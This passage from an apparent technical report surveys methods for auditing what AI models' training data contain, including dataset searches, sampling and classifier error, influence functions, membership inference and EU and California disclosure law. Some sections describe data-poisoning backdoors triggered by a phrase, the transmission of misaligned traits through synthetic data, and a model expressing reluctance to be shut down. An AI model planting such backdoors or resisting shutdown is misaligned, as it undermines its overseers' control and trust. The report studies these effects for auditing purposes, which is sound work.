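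The most serious discovery was child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public list of 5 billion image links with captions, released in 2022. Its developers withdrew the list in December 2023 after a researcher named Thiel found the material (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*). The developers released a new version in August 2024 without the links to the detected material.

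LAION-5B came with a public tool for searching its images by text. Open access made the discovery possible, but companies had already trained Stable Diffusion and other image generators on parts of the dataset, and cleaning it could not change those models.

### Audits from 2025

Altemir Marinas and colleagues point out that two earlier studies of harmful web text covered only 1% of Common Crawl's files and a million random pages. They instead indexed 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text that the SwissAI project had prepared for training a language model. Most kinds of search took less than 0.2 seconds on average, but searches that allowed misspellings averaged up to 3.5 seconds.

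Xu and colleagues used their index to look for leaked test questions. They cut each question or passage from 24 benchmarks into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and counted it as contaminated if at least 80% of the pieces appeared in the corpus. Twelve benchmarks had more than trivial contamination, and the rate reached 40% for SQuAD, a reading test. Most of the contaminated questions appeared with their correct answers. Auditors of dangerous capabilities should run the same check on their own tests, because a model that has memorised the answers will seem to know more about the subject than it does.

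Hong and colleagues looked for personal information in DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion image links and captions. They downloaded a random 0.1% of it, or 12.8 million items. To find résumés, they searched the text in the images for words such as "curriculum vitae" and found 3,770 items, of which 3,634 still had a working image. After they removed illegible, fake and irrelevant documents, 805 remained. They then looked for each person online and confirmed 168 as real.

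Scaling up from the sample, they estimated that the full dataset contained 136,000 to 200,000 such résumés. This is a lower limit, because the keyword search missed some résumés and some real people have no public profile. They also found passports, credit cards and children's birth certificates. The dataset's compilers had warned that it probably contained sensitive data, but only the search showed what kinds and roughly how much.

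### Why a few hundred documents can matter

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that text making up a millionth of the corpus can still affect a model, though an auditor might ignore a subject with so small a share. They studied backdoors, which change a model's behavior only when a particular trigger appears in its prompt.

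The researchers pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each model's training data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the backdoor. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

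This doesn't show that 250 papers would teach a model virology, because all the planted documents taught the same link between one trigger and one simple response. A field like virology consists of many separate facts, and a model may need to see each one several times. As a hypothetical example, if a model needed ten mentions of each of 2,000 facts, it would need 20,000 mentions in total, though one document could cover several facts.

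Souly and colleagues do not settle whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. They also did not test whether the backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

A few documents might still add important knowledge if the model has learned almost everything else it needs. For example, a model that already understands the surrounding biology could learn one missing result from a few papers. Rathi and Radford's finding that a little leftover medical text restores much of a model's medical ability supports this possibility. So an auditor can't assume that rare text is harmless, and has to consider how likely a search is to find it.

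### How much a random sample can rule out

Suppose a corpus has a billion documents and 250 of them matter. An auditor reads a million at random, which is 0.1% of the corpus. Each of the 250 has a 99.9% chance of being outside the sample, so the chance that the sample contains none of them is

0.999^250 ≈ 0.78, or 78%.

Suppose the auditor reads the million documents and finds nothing. The usual 95% limit is the number of relevant documents, K, at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

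0.999^K = 0.05, which gives K ≈ 3,000.

The corpus could therefore still contain about 3,000 relevant documents, twelve times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to create a backdoor. The table gives results and reading times for other sample sizes, assuming ten seconds per document.

| Documents read | Chance of missing all 250 | Relevant documents a clean sample still allows | Reading time |
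|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.8% | About 300,000 | 28 hours |
| 1 million | 78% | About 3,000 | 2,800 hours |
| 10 million | 8% | About 300 | 28,000 hours |
| 100 million | Almost zero | About 28 | 280,000 hours |

These figures assume that the auditor picks documents one by one. Picking whole files is easier but can make a miss much more likely. A random sample of 1% of the documents would miss all 250 only 8% of the time. But if all 250 came from one website and ended up in the same file, a random sample of 1% of the files would miss them 99% of the time.

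Random samples work well for common material. The CommonPool audit also sampled 0.1% of its dataset, and the 168 confirmed résumés it found were enough to give a usefully narrow estimate of the total. If the dataset had contained only 250 such résumés, the same audit would most likely have found none.

Ten seconds is also too short to judge a hard case. Deciding whether a technical paper would help someone make a weapon might take an hour and require specialist training. A language model can read far more documents than people can, but it will misjudge some of them, so an auditor who uses one faces the same problems as with any other classifier.

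### How errors accumulate in a classifier

A classifier can check every document, which avoids the sampling problem. Its accuracy is measured by its recall (the share of relevant documents it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of irrelevant documents it flags).

Suppose 10,000 documents out of a billion are relevant, and a classifier has 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Then:

- true hits = 0.90 × 10,000 = 9,000
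- false alarms = 0.001 × 999,990,000 ≈ 1,000,000
- share of flagged documents that are relevant = 9,000 / 1,009,000 ≈ 0.9%

The classifier also misses 1,000 relevant documents. An error rate of one in a thousand is high here because irrelevant documents outnumber relevant ones by 100,000 to one. For half of the flagged documents to be relevant, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 110,000.

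False alarms matter much less to a developer filtering the data than to an auditor. Mistakenly deleting a million harmless documents removes 0.1% of the corpus, and the developer never has to read them. O'Brien and colleagues could therefore accept removing too much in *Deep Ignorance*. An auditor who wants to report what the corpus contains has to tell the 9,000 true hits from the million false ones.

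A second classifier could recheck the flagged documents. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, it would keep 8,100 true hits and only 1,000 false ones. In practice, two classifiers tend to misclassify the same documents. If the first wrongly flags a textbook chapter on vaccine production, the second often will too.

The auditor can estimate how many of the flagged documents are relevant by reading a random 10,000 of them. About 89 would be relevant, which implies a total of roughly 7,000 to 11,000. The relevant documents that the classifier missed are much harder to count, because only about one in a million unflagged documents is relevant and a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none.

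Auditors therefore usually estimate recall on a separate set of labelled examples, which may be easier than the real corpus. CommonPool's developers used a face detector so that the download software could blur faces, and in their own test it found 90.5% of them. But when Hong and colleagues checked 139 images that contained faces and came with people's names and details such as religion or ethnicity, the detector had missed faces in 20 (14%). They estimate that at least 100 million images in the full dataset have faces that it failed to mark.

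### Problems that better searching doesn't solve

Harm depends on context, so even a perfect search tool would return documents that are hard to judge. Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched part of a dataset of educational web pages for the phrase "vaccines cause autism". The top results included a page promoting the claim, a page that answered the question with "No", and a report of a court ruling against the claim. In the German data, an advertisement for a mug was among the top results for a rude phrase meaning "shut up".

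Biology is harder still, because the same passage on how a virus spreads could help a vaccine researcher or an attacker. An auditor has to decide which passages to treat as hazardous before counting them, so two careful auditors could report very different totals for the same corpus.

Finding harmful text in the training data also doesn't show how it affects the model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites evidence that harmful pretraining data sometimes makes a model safer and sometimes less safe.

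Dangerous knowledge may also be spread across documents that are each harmless. One paper might describe a laboratory technique, another the properties of an organism, and a third a common mistake and how to avoid it. A classifier that reads one document at a time would correctly pass all three. Checking combinations is impractical, because even 10,000 papers form about 50 million pairs, and most pairs contain unrelated papers.

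Searches can also miss content because of its language or format. Hong and colleagues searched CommonPool only for English text. Their software flagged possible names in the captions of 1.3 million items and in the images of 3.3 million, so a search of the captions alone would have missed most of the items flagged for their images. Many of these detections were false, but the comparison shows how much text can be in images rather than in captions, which are easier to search. Text in scanned papers, tables and diagrams can be missed in the same way. An exact search can also fail because of a misspelling or a stray quotation mark before a word.

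A model may have learned from more than the web corpus. Developers can also license books and journals, generate synthetic text with other models, and train on questions and exercises after pretraining. Moonshot, for example, traced Kimi K3.1 Pro's growing ability to attack software to exercises as well as text. If a company writes such exercises itself, a search of web pages won't find them.

Even the web portion of the training data may differ from the auditor's copy. Datasets such as CommonPool consist of links to images, which each user has to download. When Hong and colleagues did so in April 2025, 21.4% of the links failed, although all of them had worked two years earlier. A model trained in 2023 could have learned from images that a later auditor can no longer download.

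An auditor without the developer's final corpus may have to search Common Crawl instead. Finding a dangerous document there doesn't prove that the model trained on it, since the developer's filters may have removed it. Not finding it in the snapshots the developer used is better evidence that the model didn't train on it, but the document could still have come from another source.

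## Studies linking training data to model capabilities

An auditor who finds a virology paper in a training corpus still doesn't know what the model learned from it. Researchers have used public training data to study which abilities the data produce. When a developer releases a model but keeps its training data secret, they have also tried to infer the contents from the model itself.

### Fact frequency and recall

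Models are better at recalling facts that appear often in their training data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, using trivia questions and models whose training data are public. For a question about where Dante was born, for example, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open-weight model, answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

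The counts are rough. The researchers read 300 of the matching documents and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, so ten matches may amount to three or four statements of the fact. People who could see the background text did best on the questions with the fewest matches, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder.

To test for a causal link, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any documents that matched a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell a lot on questions with many matching documents in the original data, but only a little on those with few, which the original model had mostly got wrong. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which probably explains a small part of the decline.

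In a comparison of five public corpora, facts common in one were usually common in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. An auditor without the developer's data could therefore use a public corpus to estimate how often a fact appeared in a model's training data. The estimate would be wrong for any subject the developer had filtered out.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined frequency with model size. They asked 16 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked automatically whether the references were real. They then fitted the formula

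quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is a curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The fitted constants α and β set how much each factor matters, and γ shifts the whole curve. The two factors explained 60% of the variation in quality.

A tenfold increase in parameters raised quality by about 0.22 in the Llama family, and a tenfold increase in publications on a topic raised it by about 0.08 across all the families. By these figures, a model ten times as large could do equally well on a topic with about 1/600 as many publications. A large model may therefore learn subjects that are too rare for a small one to learn. However, the formula leaves 40% of the variation unexplained and uses publication counts in place of the training data itself, so it can't establish whether a particular model knows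 a particular fact.

### Influence functions

Counting treats all matching documents as equally important. Influence functions instead estimate how a model would change if one document had slightly more weight in training. The basic formula is

change in f ≈ −ε × ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, z is the document, ε is the extra weight the document receives, and f is whatever the auditor wants to explain, usually the log-probability of a particular answer. L(z, θ) is the model's loss on the document, and its gradient ∇L describes how that loss changes with each of the model's weights. The minus sign reflects the fact that training lowers the loss. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the overall training loss curves around the current weights. Where it curves sharply, one document moves the weights less because the rest of the data constrain them more. ∇f converts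 the change in the weights into a change in the answer.

Suppose a model has a single weight, with ∇f = 2, H = 4 and ∇L = −6. The change in f is then −ε × 2 × ¼ × (−6) = 3ε. If H were 12, the same document would have a third of the effect.

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, so nobody can compute it exactly for a large model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, found an approximation that works for models with up to 52 billion parameters. For simple factual questions, the 100 most influential passages often contained the information needed for the answer, whatever the model's size. But no single passage mattered very much. In eight cases they plotted, adding another copy of any one passage would have multiplied the answer's probability by less than 2.7, and usually by less than 1.1.

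In larger models, the training passages that most influenced an answer shared less wording with it. In one test, an AI assistant said it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared phrases such as "continue existing" with that answer. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage came from a science fiction novel in which a ship's computer is reluctant to part from its crew. A keyword search would be good at finding the first kind of passage but not the second.

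Word order also mattered. A passage had a significant influence only if the words related to the question came before the words related to the answer. A document that names a disease and then its cause might therefore do little to help a model that is given the cause and asked for the disease. Even with a correct list of the facts in a corpus, an auditor could not tell from the list in which direction a model can use each fact.

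Reasoning and factual recall seem to depend on different pretraining documents. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on two Cohere models. They used 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics problems for each model, then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents.

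| | Model with 7 billion parameters | Model with 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematics problems with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |

The influential documents for mathematics tended to demonstrate a method. For problems about finding the slope of a line, they included code and textbook formulas for calculating slopes, and the same documents influenced the model's answers to many problems with different numbers. Removing every document that states a particular answer would therefore do little to stop a model from working it out. If laboratory troubleshooting is similar, some of a model's skill at it could come from harmless documents about general fault-finding, but nobody has tested this.

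Ruis and colleagues could search only a sample of the data, because ranking all of it for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining. The documents that supplied the mathematics answers might have been outside the sample. The researchers consider this unlikely, partly because they found many of the intermediate steps in sampled documents that had little influence.

Influence scores are estimates that describe small changes around the finished model, so Grosse and colleagues expect them to miss larger reorganisations during training. Neither study accounted for the effects of fine-tuning data, which is a serious gap when auditing a safety-trained model.

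### Facts that no document states

A model can also learn a fact that is not stated in any of its training documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance between known cities and places with invented names, such as "City 50337". No statement identified the places, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away from them. The model could afterwards identify City 50337 as Paris and name its country and a typical food, without seeing the distances again or writing out its reasoning.

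Searching the fine-tuning data for "Paris" next to "City 50337" would find nothing. The researchers use the city to represent a dangerous fact that a developer has deleted wherever it was stated, though clues to it remain in other documents.

The experiment made the inference easier because the model saw about 5,000 statements for each place, all in a similar form, and already knew a lot of geography. Even so, success was unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated patterns. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task the researchers gave to both, so the ability may grow as models improve. Clues to a real hazardous fact would be fewer and scattered through trillions of unrelated tokens, and the study does not establish whether models could combine them.

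### Subliminal learning

In the distance experiment, a careful reader with a map could have worked out the answer from the training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) describe a case where reading the data wouldn't help. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour passed between models in the same way.

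The effect requires the teacher and student to share a base model. Cloud and colleagues helped explain this by proving that if two models start from the same weights and one learns to imitate the other's outputs, even on unrelated data, its weights move towards the other's. In a small demonstration, a network recognised more than half of a set of handwritten digits after training only on random noise paired with extra outputs from a network that had learned the digits. This worked only when both networks had started from the same weights.

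In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open-weight models with LoRA, whose "rank" sets how many parameters it adds. Subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It appeared in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1.

How often the trait appeared also depended on the system prompt. In one experiment, Qwen's chance of naming a wolf as its favourite animal rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the system prompt matched the one used in fine-tuning. Without a system prompt, it was only 12.9%. An auditor who used a different system prompt from the developer's could easily miss the trait.

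The title of Nief and colleagues' paper may be too strong. The digit experiment used a small network, not a LoRA adapter on a language model. Much of the original evidence also came from OpenAI models fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service, and the company doesn't publish its fine-tuning method. But the new results suggest that the effect is fragile in the open-weight models tested so far.

The traits were also simple, and none of these experiments passed on detailed scientific knowledge. Nature Asia, summarising the version published in *Nature* in 2026, reports that further research is needed on how more complex traits might pass between models. The lesson for auditors is that harmless-looking synthetic data may carry something over from the model that wrote it, so a description of the data should name that model.

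Casper and colleagues say that researchers still lack a practical theory for predicting what capabilities will emerge from a given set of training data.

### Membership inference

Auditors who don't have the training data must infer what it contained from the model. Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in the training set. A model usually assigns a text a slightly higher probability after training on it, so the simplest test measures that probability. But some texts are easy to predict even without training on them, so stronger tests compare the model with reference models.

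Researchers often measure how well a test identifies training texts by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the test gives a random training text a higher score than a random text from outside the training set, so guessing gives 0.5. Some early studies reported an AUC of about 0.8, but they compared older training texts with newer texts from outside the training set, so a test could succeed by distinguishing old texts from new ones.

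Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by choosing the members at random. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on parts of C4, and used 128 reference models in each test. When a model saw each text once and had the standard amount of data for its size, the AUC stayed below 0.7, with 0.699 for an 85-million-parameter model and 0.553 for the largest model. A 140-million-parameter model reached 0.753 after one pass through a smaller dataset and 0.797 after ten passes through a standard-sized one.

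The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models and the order in which it is used. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested a model trained with the institute's full recipe, repeating the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining with some documents swapped for new ones. They matched the new documents in pairs by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one from each pair to include. The institute's own version of the model, otherwise trained on the same data in the same order, served as an almost perfect reference model.

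The table shows how the results for documents that the model trained on once depended on the reference model. The last column gives the number of matched pairs an auditor would need for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a whole collection.

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None (best method) | 0.566 | Not reported |
| Earlier published version of the same model | 0.603 | 87 |
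| Model retrained on the same data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Identical model without the documents | 0.767 | 13 |

Even with the ideal reference, the basic test caught only 3.8% of the training documents at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the others. If only 0.2% of the candidate documents had been in the training data, more than 99 of every 100 flagged documents would be false alarms. With a separate threshold for each type of text, the test caught 52% of short posts from a question-and-answer site but only 5.5% of scientific papers, which are probably the more important source for an audit of hazardous biology.

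Repetition made detection much easier. For scientific papers, the detection rate was 6% after one exposure, 41% after four and 79% after eight, though the last two figures are imprecise because each rests on only about 100 pairs. Later training weakened the effect of earlier documents, and those seen early in the run kept at most about 21% of their peak effect by the end. Safety training may do little to hide what remains, since the institute's full process for turning the model into an assistant preserved 89% of the average effect.

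A fact can be common in the training data even if every document that states it is hard to detect there. A model trained once on each of 1,000 differently worded accounts of an experiment will probably learn the result, but a membership test could miss nearly all of the accounts. Testing them as a collection would work better if the auditor had similar texts that were certainly not in the training data.

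Auditors need those comparison texts to distinguish a model trained on a specific document from one trained widely in its field. Banaei and colleagues found that training a model on scientific papers also made papers outside its training data more predictable, and that this shift was almost twice as large as the effect of training on a particular paper. Confusing the two kinds of model would be a serious error in a copyright dispute. It matters less in a capability audit, where broad training in the field may be the greater concern, although the model might have learned only the style of scientific papers.

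### Extracting memorised text

Another approach is to give the model the beginning of a document and see whether it continues the text word for word. If it reproduces a long and distinctive passage, it almost certainly trained on that passage, though perhaps from a quotation or another copy of the document.

A model that fails once may succeed on a later attempt, because it picks its words partly at random. If each attempt has a chance q of reproducing the passage, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

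1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Hayes and colleagues applied this measure to the 1,000 texts that their membership test had flagged most strongly, 713 of which were training texts. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated its chance of producing the next 50. Even for the training text that was easiest to extract, that chance was only about 1 in 100,000, so a 90% chance of extracting it would take about 230,000 attempts.

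The model had therefore seen hundreds of these texts but could recite essentially none of them. Its inability to recite a text is very weak evidence that the text was missing from its training data. It is also weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge in the text, since a model can learn what a paper found without memorising its sentences. A model can also recite a passage without being able to use the information in it.

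### What a tokenizer reveals

Open-weight models come with a tokenizer, which divides text into tokens and can provide clues about the proportions of different kinds of training data. Developers usually build it by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair in a body of text. The tokenizer records the merges in order, showing which pair was most common at each stage.

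Suppose a tokenizer's training text contained only English and computer code, and that the auditor has typical samples of both. The pair "th" appears 25 times per thousand characters in the English sample and 5 times in the code. A semicolon followed by a new line appears 15 times in the code and never in the English. If the tokenizer merged "th" first, then for a share of English e,

25e + 5(1 − e) ≥ 15(1 − e)

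which means that e is at least 29%. Each further merge adds more limits like this one, and a modern tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, so together they can narrow the estimate considerably.

The method suits broad categories, such as languages or the split between code and prose. A few thousand virology papers would be too small a share of the text to noticeably change the order of the merges. Developers may also build the tokenizer from a different sample than the model's training data, or reuse an older model's tokenizer. In either case, the estimate would describe the wrong data.

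### Matching answers to training text

When the training data are public, an auditor can search them for text the model wrote. OLMoTrace does this for the OLMo models. It looks for long stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the data, favours those made of unusual words, and shows the documents that contain them.

A match between a model's answer and its training data proves that the text was available during training, but not that it caused the answer. If a model gives the founding date of the World Health Organization, OLMoTrace might find a page with the same sentence, but thousands of other pages give the date, and the model would probably have answered in the same way without that one. The documents that caused the answer may also share no wording with it. Ruis and colleagues found that some influential documents had the right answer in Spanish or Portuguese, and that those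 influencing answers to mathematics problems often contained only a method. Establishing a cause would require retraining the model without the documents, as Kandpal and colleagues did.

### Why missing text proves little

The accuracy figures for membership inference show how unequal positive and negative results can be. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain paper was in the training data, and uses Banaei and colleagues' basic test with the ideal reference model. If the test flags the paper, the probability rises to

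0.038 / (0.038 + 0.01) ≈ 79%

If the test doesn't flag it, the probability falls only to

0.962 / (0.962 + 0.99) ≈ 49%

An auditor therefore learns very little from a negative result. Searching the full training corpus is a much better way to show that a particular text is absent, but the developer has to share the data, and an outsider may also want something like a cryptographic proof that the model was trained on that corpus and nothing else.

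A model may know a paper's contents even if the paper is proven absent from its training data, because it could have learned the same facts from a review article or a translation, or inferred them from other documents. Finding the paper in the training data does establish exposure, and many copies or restatements make it likely that the model learned the main facts. The elicitation tests described in earlier sections address whether the model can use those facts.

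## Developer disclosure of training data

Most developers of open-weight models describe their training data rather than release it. How much an auditor can conclude depends on how detailed the description is and whether anyone has checked it.

### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, December 2025) scores 13 AI companies on 100 pieces of information they could disclose. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, partly because the researchers raised the standard for several items and added new ones. Training data remained one of the subjects companies disclosed least about.

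Companies that publish model weights don't necessarily describe their training data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the five open-weight developers scored higher overall than the eight closed ones. But three well-known open-weight developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, were in the bottom half, with Alibaba scoring 26 and DeepSeek 32. Meta released its flagship model Llama 4 without a technical report, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

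Fully open projects publish far more about their training data. OLMo's training data are public, and the Swiss AI Initiative released the code that prepares the training data for its 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Apertus models. Outsiders can therefore examine the data.

Developers who filter their training data typically state in a single sentence that they removed harmful content. This leaves open whether "harmful" covered virology papers or only abuse and obscenity, whether the filter worked in every language, and whether the developer also applied it to data used after pretraining. The statement also omits the two most useful numbers, which are how much text the filter removed and what share of the relevant documents it missed. Casper and colleagues note that model cards, the documents that accompany released models, often omit the amount of data filtered and the computing power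 used for filtering. This makes it hard to work out why filtering succeeded in some models and failed in others.

A developer can disclose useful information about its training data without listing documents. For a capability audit, Moonshot's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with a version trained on the untrimmed data is more useful than a long list of websites, though outsiders must rely on Moonshot's own account of it.

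### The EU's public summary

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of the content used for training. The summary must follow the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) and cover every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning.

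| Part of the template | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| General information | Names of the developer and model, any model it builds on, release date in the EU, types of content, languages, latest collection date, and amount of data within broad ranges |
| Public datasets | Names and links for large datasets, and a general description of the others |
| Licensed datasets | Whether there are any, and whether they contain text, images or other media |
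| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Data the developer collected online | Names, purposes and behaviour of its crawlers (programs that collect web pages), dates, types of website, and the 10% of domain names that supplied the most content |
| User data | Whether the developer used any, and which of its services the data came from |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it, or a description of any that are not on the market |
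| Other sources | A description, for example of digitised books or examples written by people |
| Processing | Measures to respect copyright opt-outs and to remove illegal content |

Small companies can list 5% of domain names or 1,000, whichever is fewer. The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. A developer that trains a model further must update its summary every six months, or sooner if the new data materially change it.

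The field for synthetic data could help an auditor judge the risk of subliminal learning, because it names the models that wrote the text.

Most of the other fields are too coarse to show whether a model learned a narrow subject. The middle range for the amount of text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A public dataset counts as large only if it exceeds 3% of the public data of its type. A developer that used 15 trillion tokens of public text could therefore leave a dataset of 400 billion tokens unnamed. By comparison, the documents on biological threats that supplied the keywords for *Deep Ignorance* totaled about 150 million tokens.

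The list of domain names might include a virology journal's website. Developers rank the domains by how much content they collected, so a site could rank high even if a filter later removed most of its pages. Companies may also count differently. *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that it was unclear whether the 10% applied to each type of content separately or to everything together.

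In the filtering field of the European Commission's template, developers only have to describe filtering of content that is illegal under EU law. Most virology papers are legal, so a developer doesn't have to say there whether it removed thousands of them or none. The template also doesn't require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources, because the Commission wanted to protect trade secrets.

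A developer that modifies someone else's model needs to summarize only the data it added, with a reference to the original. An auditor interested in virology usually cares more about the original pretraining data, but if the base model came out before August 2025, its developer may not have to describe that data until 2027.

### Confidential technical documentation

The AI Act also requires technical documentation, which includes where the training data came from and how the developer cleaned and filtered it. Developers don't have to publish this documentation, but they must provide it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models (Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* summarises the duty).

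Many open-weight models are exempt from this requirement. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) explains that free and open-source models without "systemic risk" need only a copyright policy and the public summary. A model is automatically classed as having systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the AI Office can also designate models. The exemption applies only to models whose licence allows people to use, modify and share them freely.

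A common estimate of training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, roughly a quarter of the threshold. Such a model is more than four times as large as the *Deep Ignorance* models and could contain a lot of virology knowledge, yet its developer might never have to document its data filter for regulators.

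### Compliance in 2026

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for EU summaries until January 20, 2026, and found only four, none of them from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They also assessed a document that Microsoft had published with Phi-4, an open-weight model, because the document resembled the EU template.

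The team scored each document on 242 points, which it grouped into transparency and usefulness to people whose rights the training might affect.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
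| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The scores measure how well each document fulfils the template, so a high score doesn't mean that an auditor can learn much from it. Bria scored well partly because it trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data. SmolLM3 builds on an earlier model, but its summary doesn't include that model's details. Microsoft didn't directly answer a question about whether it had used public data, and instead wrote that it follows the laws on personal information.

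In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models and restrict their sale. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with copyright rules. Some of them had not published the training-data form. Until then, many developers had supplied only brief information or none.

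Developers also rarely mention the AI Act where they share their models. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, about a month after enforcement began. Only 1,394 of more than 4.2 million repository cards, which describe models, datasets and applications, mentioned the Act, and most of those stated who was responsible for compliance rather than how anyone had complied. These figures don't measure compliance, because a developer could publish a full summary without naming the Act, and many small projects on the site probably fall outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

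### California's AB 2013

California's law AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data since January 1, 2026. It covers systems released since the start of 2022 and has no general exemption for open-weight models. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, a newsletter article, lists its 12 topics. They include:

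- the sources or owners of the datasets and how they serve the system's purpose
- the number and types of data points, which can be estimates or ranges
- copyright, licensing and personal information
- when the developer collected and first used the data
- whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why
- whether it used synthetic data

The data-cleaning requirement is potentially broader than the EU's because it isn't limited to illegal content. It would cover a filter for hazardous biology, but the law doesn't specify error rates or amounts removed. OpenAI's disclosure covers all its systems together and names only broad sources, such as public material, partner data, information from users and synthetic data.

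Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it compels speech in violation of the First Amendment and takes xAI's trade secrets. California responds that the law requires only factual, high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, so the law remained in force.

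Legislators designed both sets of summaries mainly for purposes other than auditing capabilities. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, describes the aim as helping copyright holders, privacy advocates and researchers check whether companies have respected their interests, and helping consumers choose between products. The Commission's notice also mentions research into the risks of training data, but the template requires specific details only where people need them to exercise their legal rights. A copyright holder may need to know only that a company collected pages from a certain website, whereas someone auditing a model's virology knowledge needs to know how much relevant text was left after filtering.

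Orr argues that even a much more detailed list of training data contents would not make companies accountable, because it would not show why they chose or rejected particular data. For a capability audit, which data they used usually matters more than why they chose it. The definition of "hazardous" is an exception, because if it covers the wrong documents, a filter with a low miss rate can still leave hazardous ones in the training data.

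### Levels of disclosure

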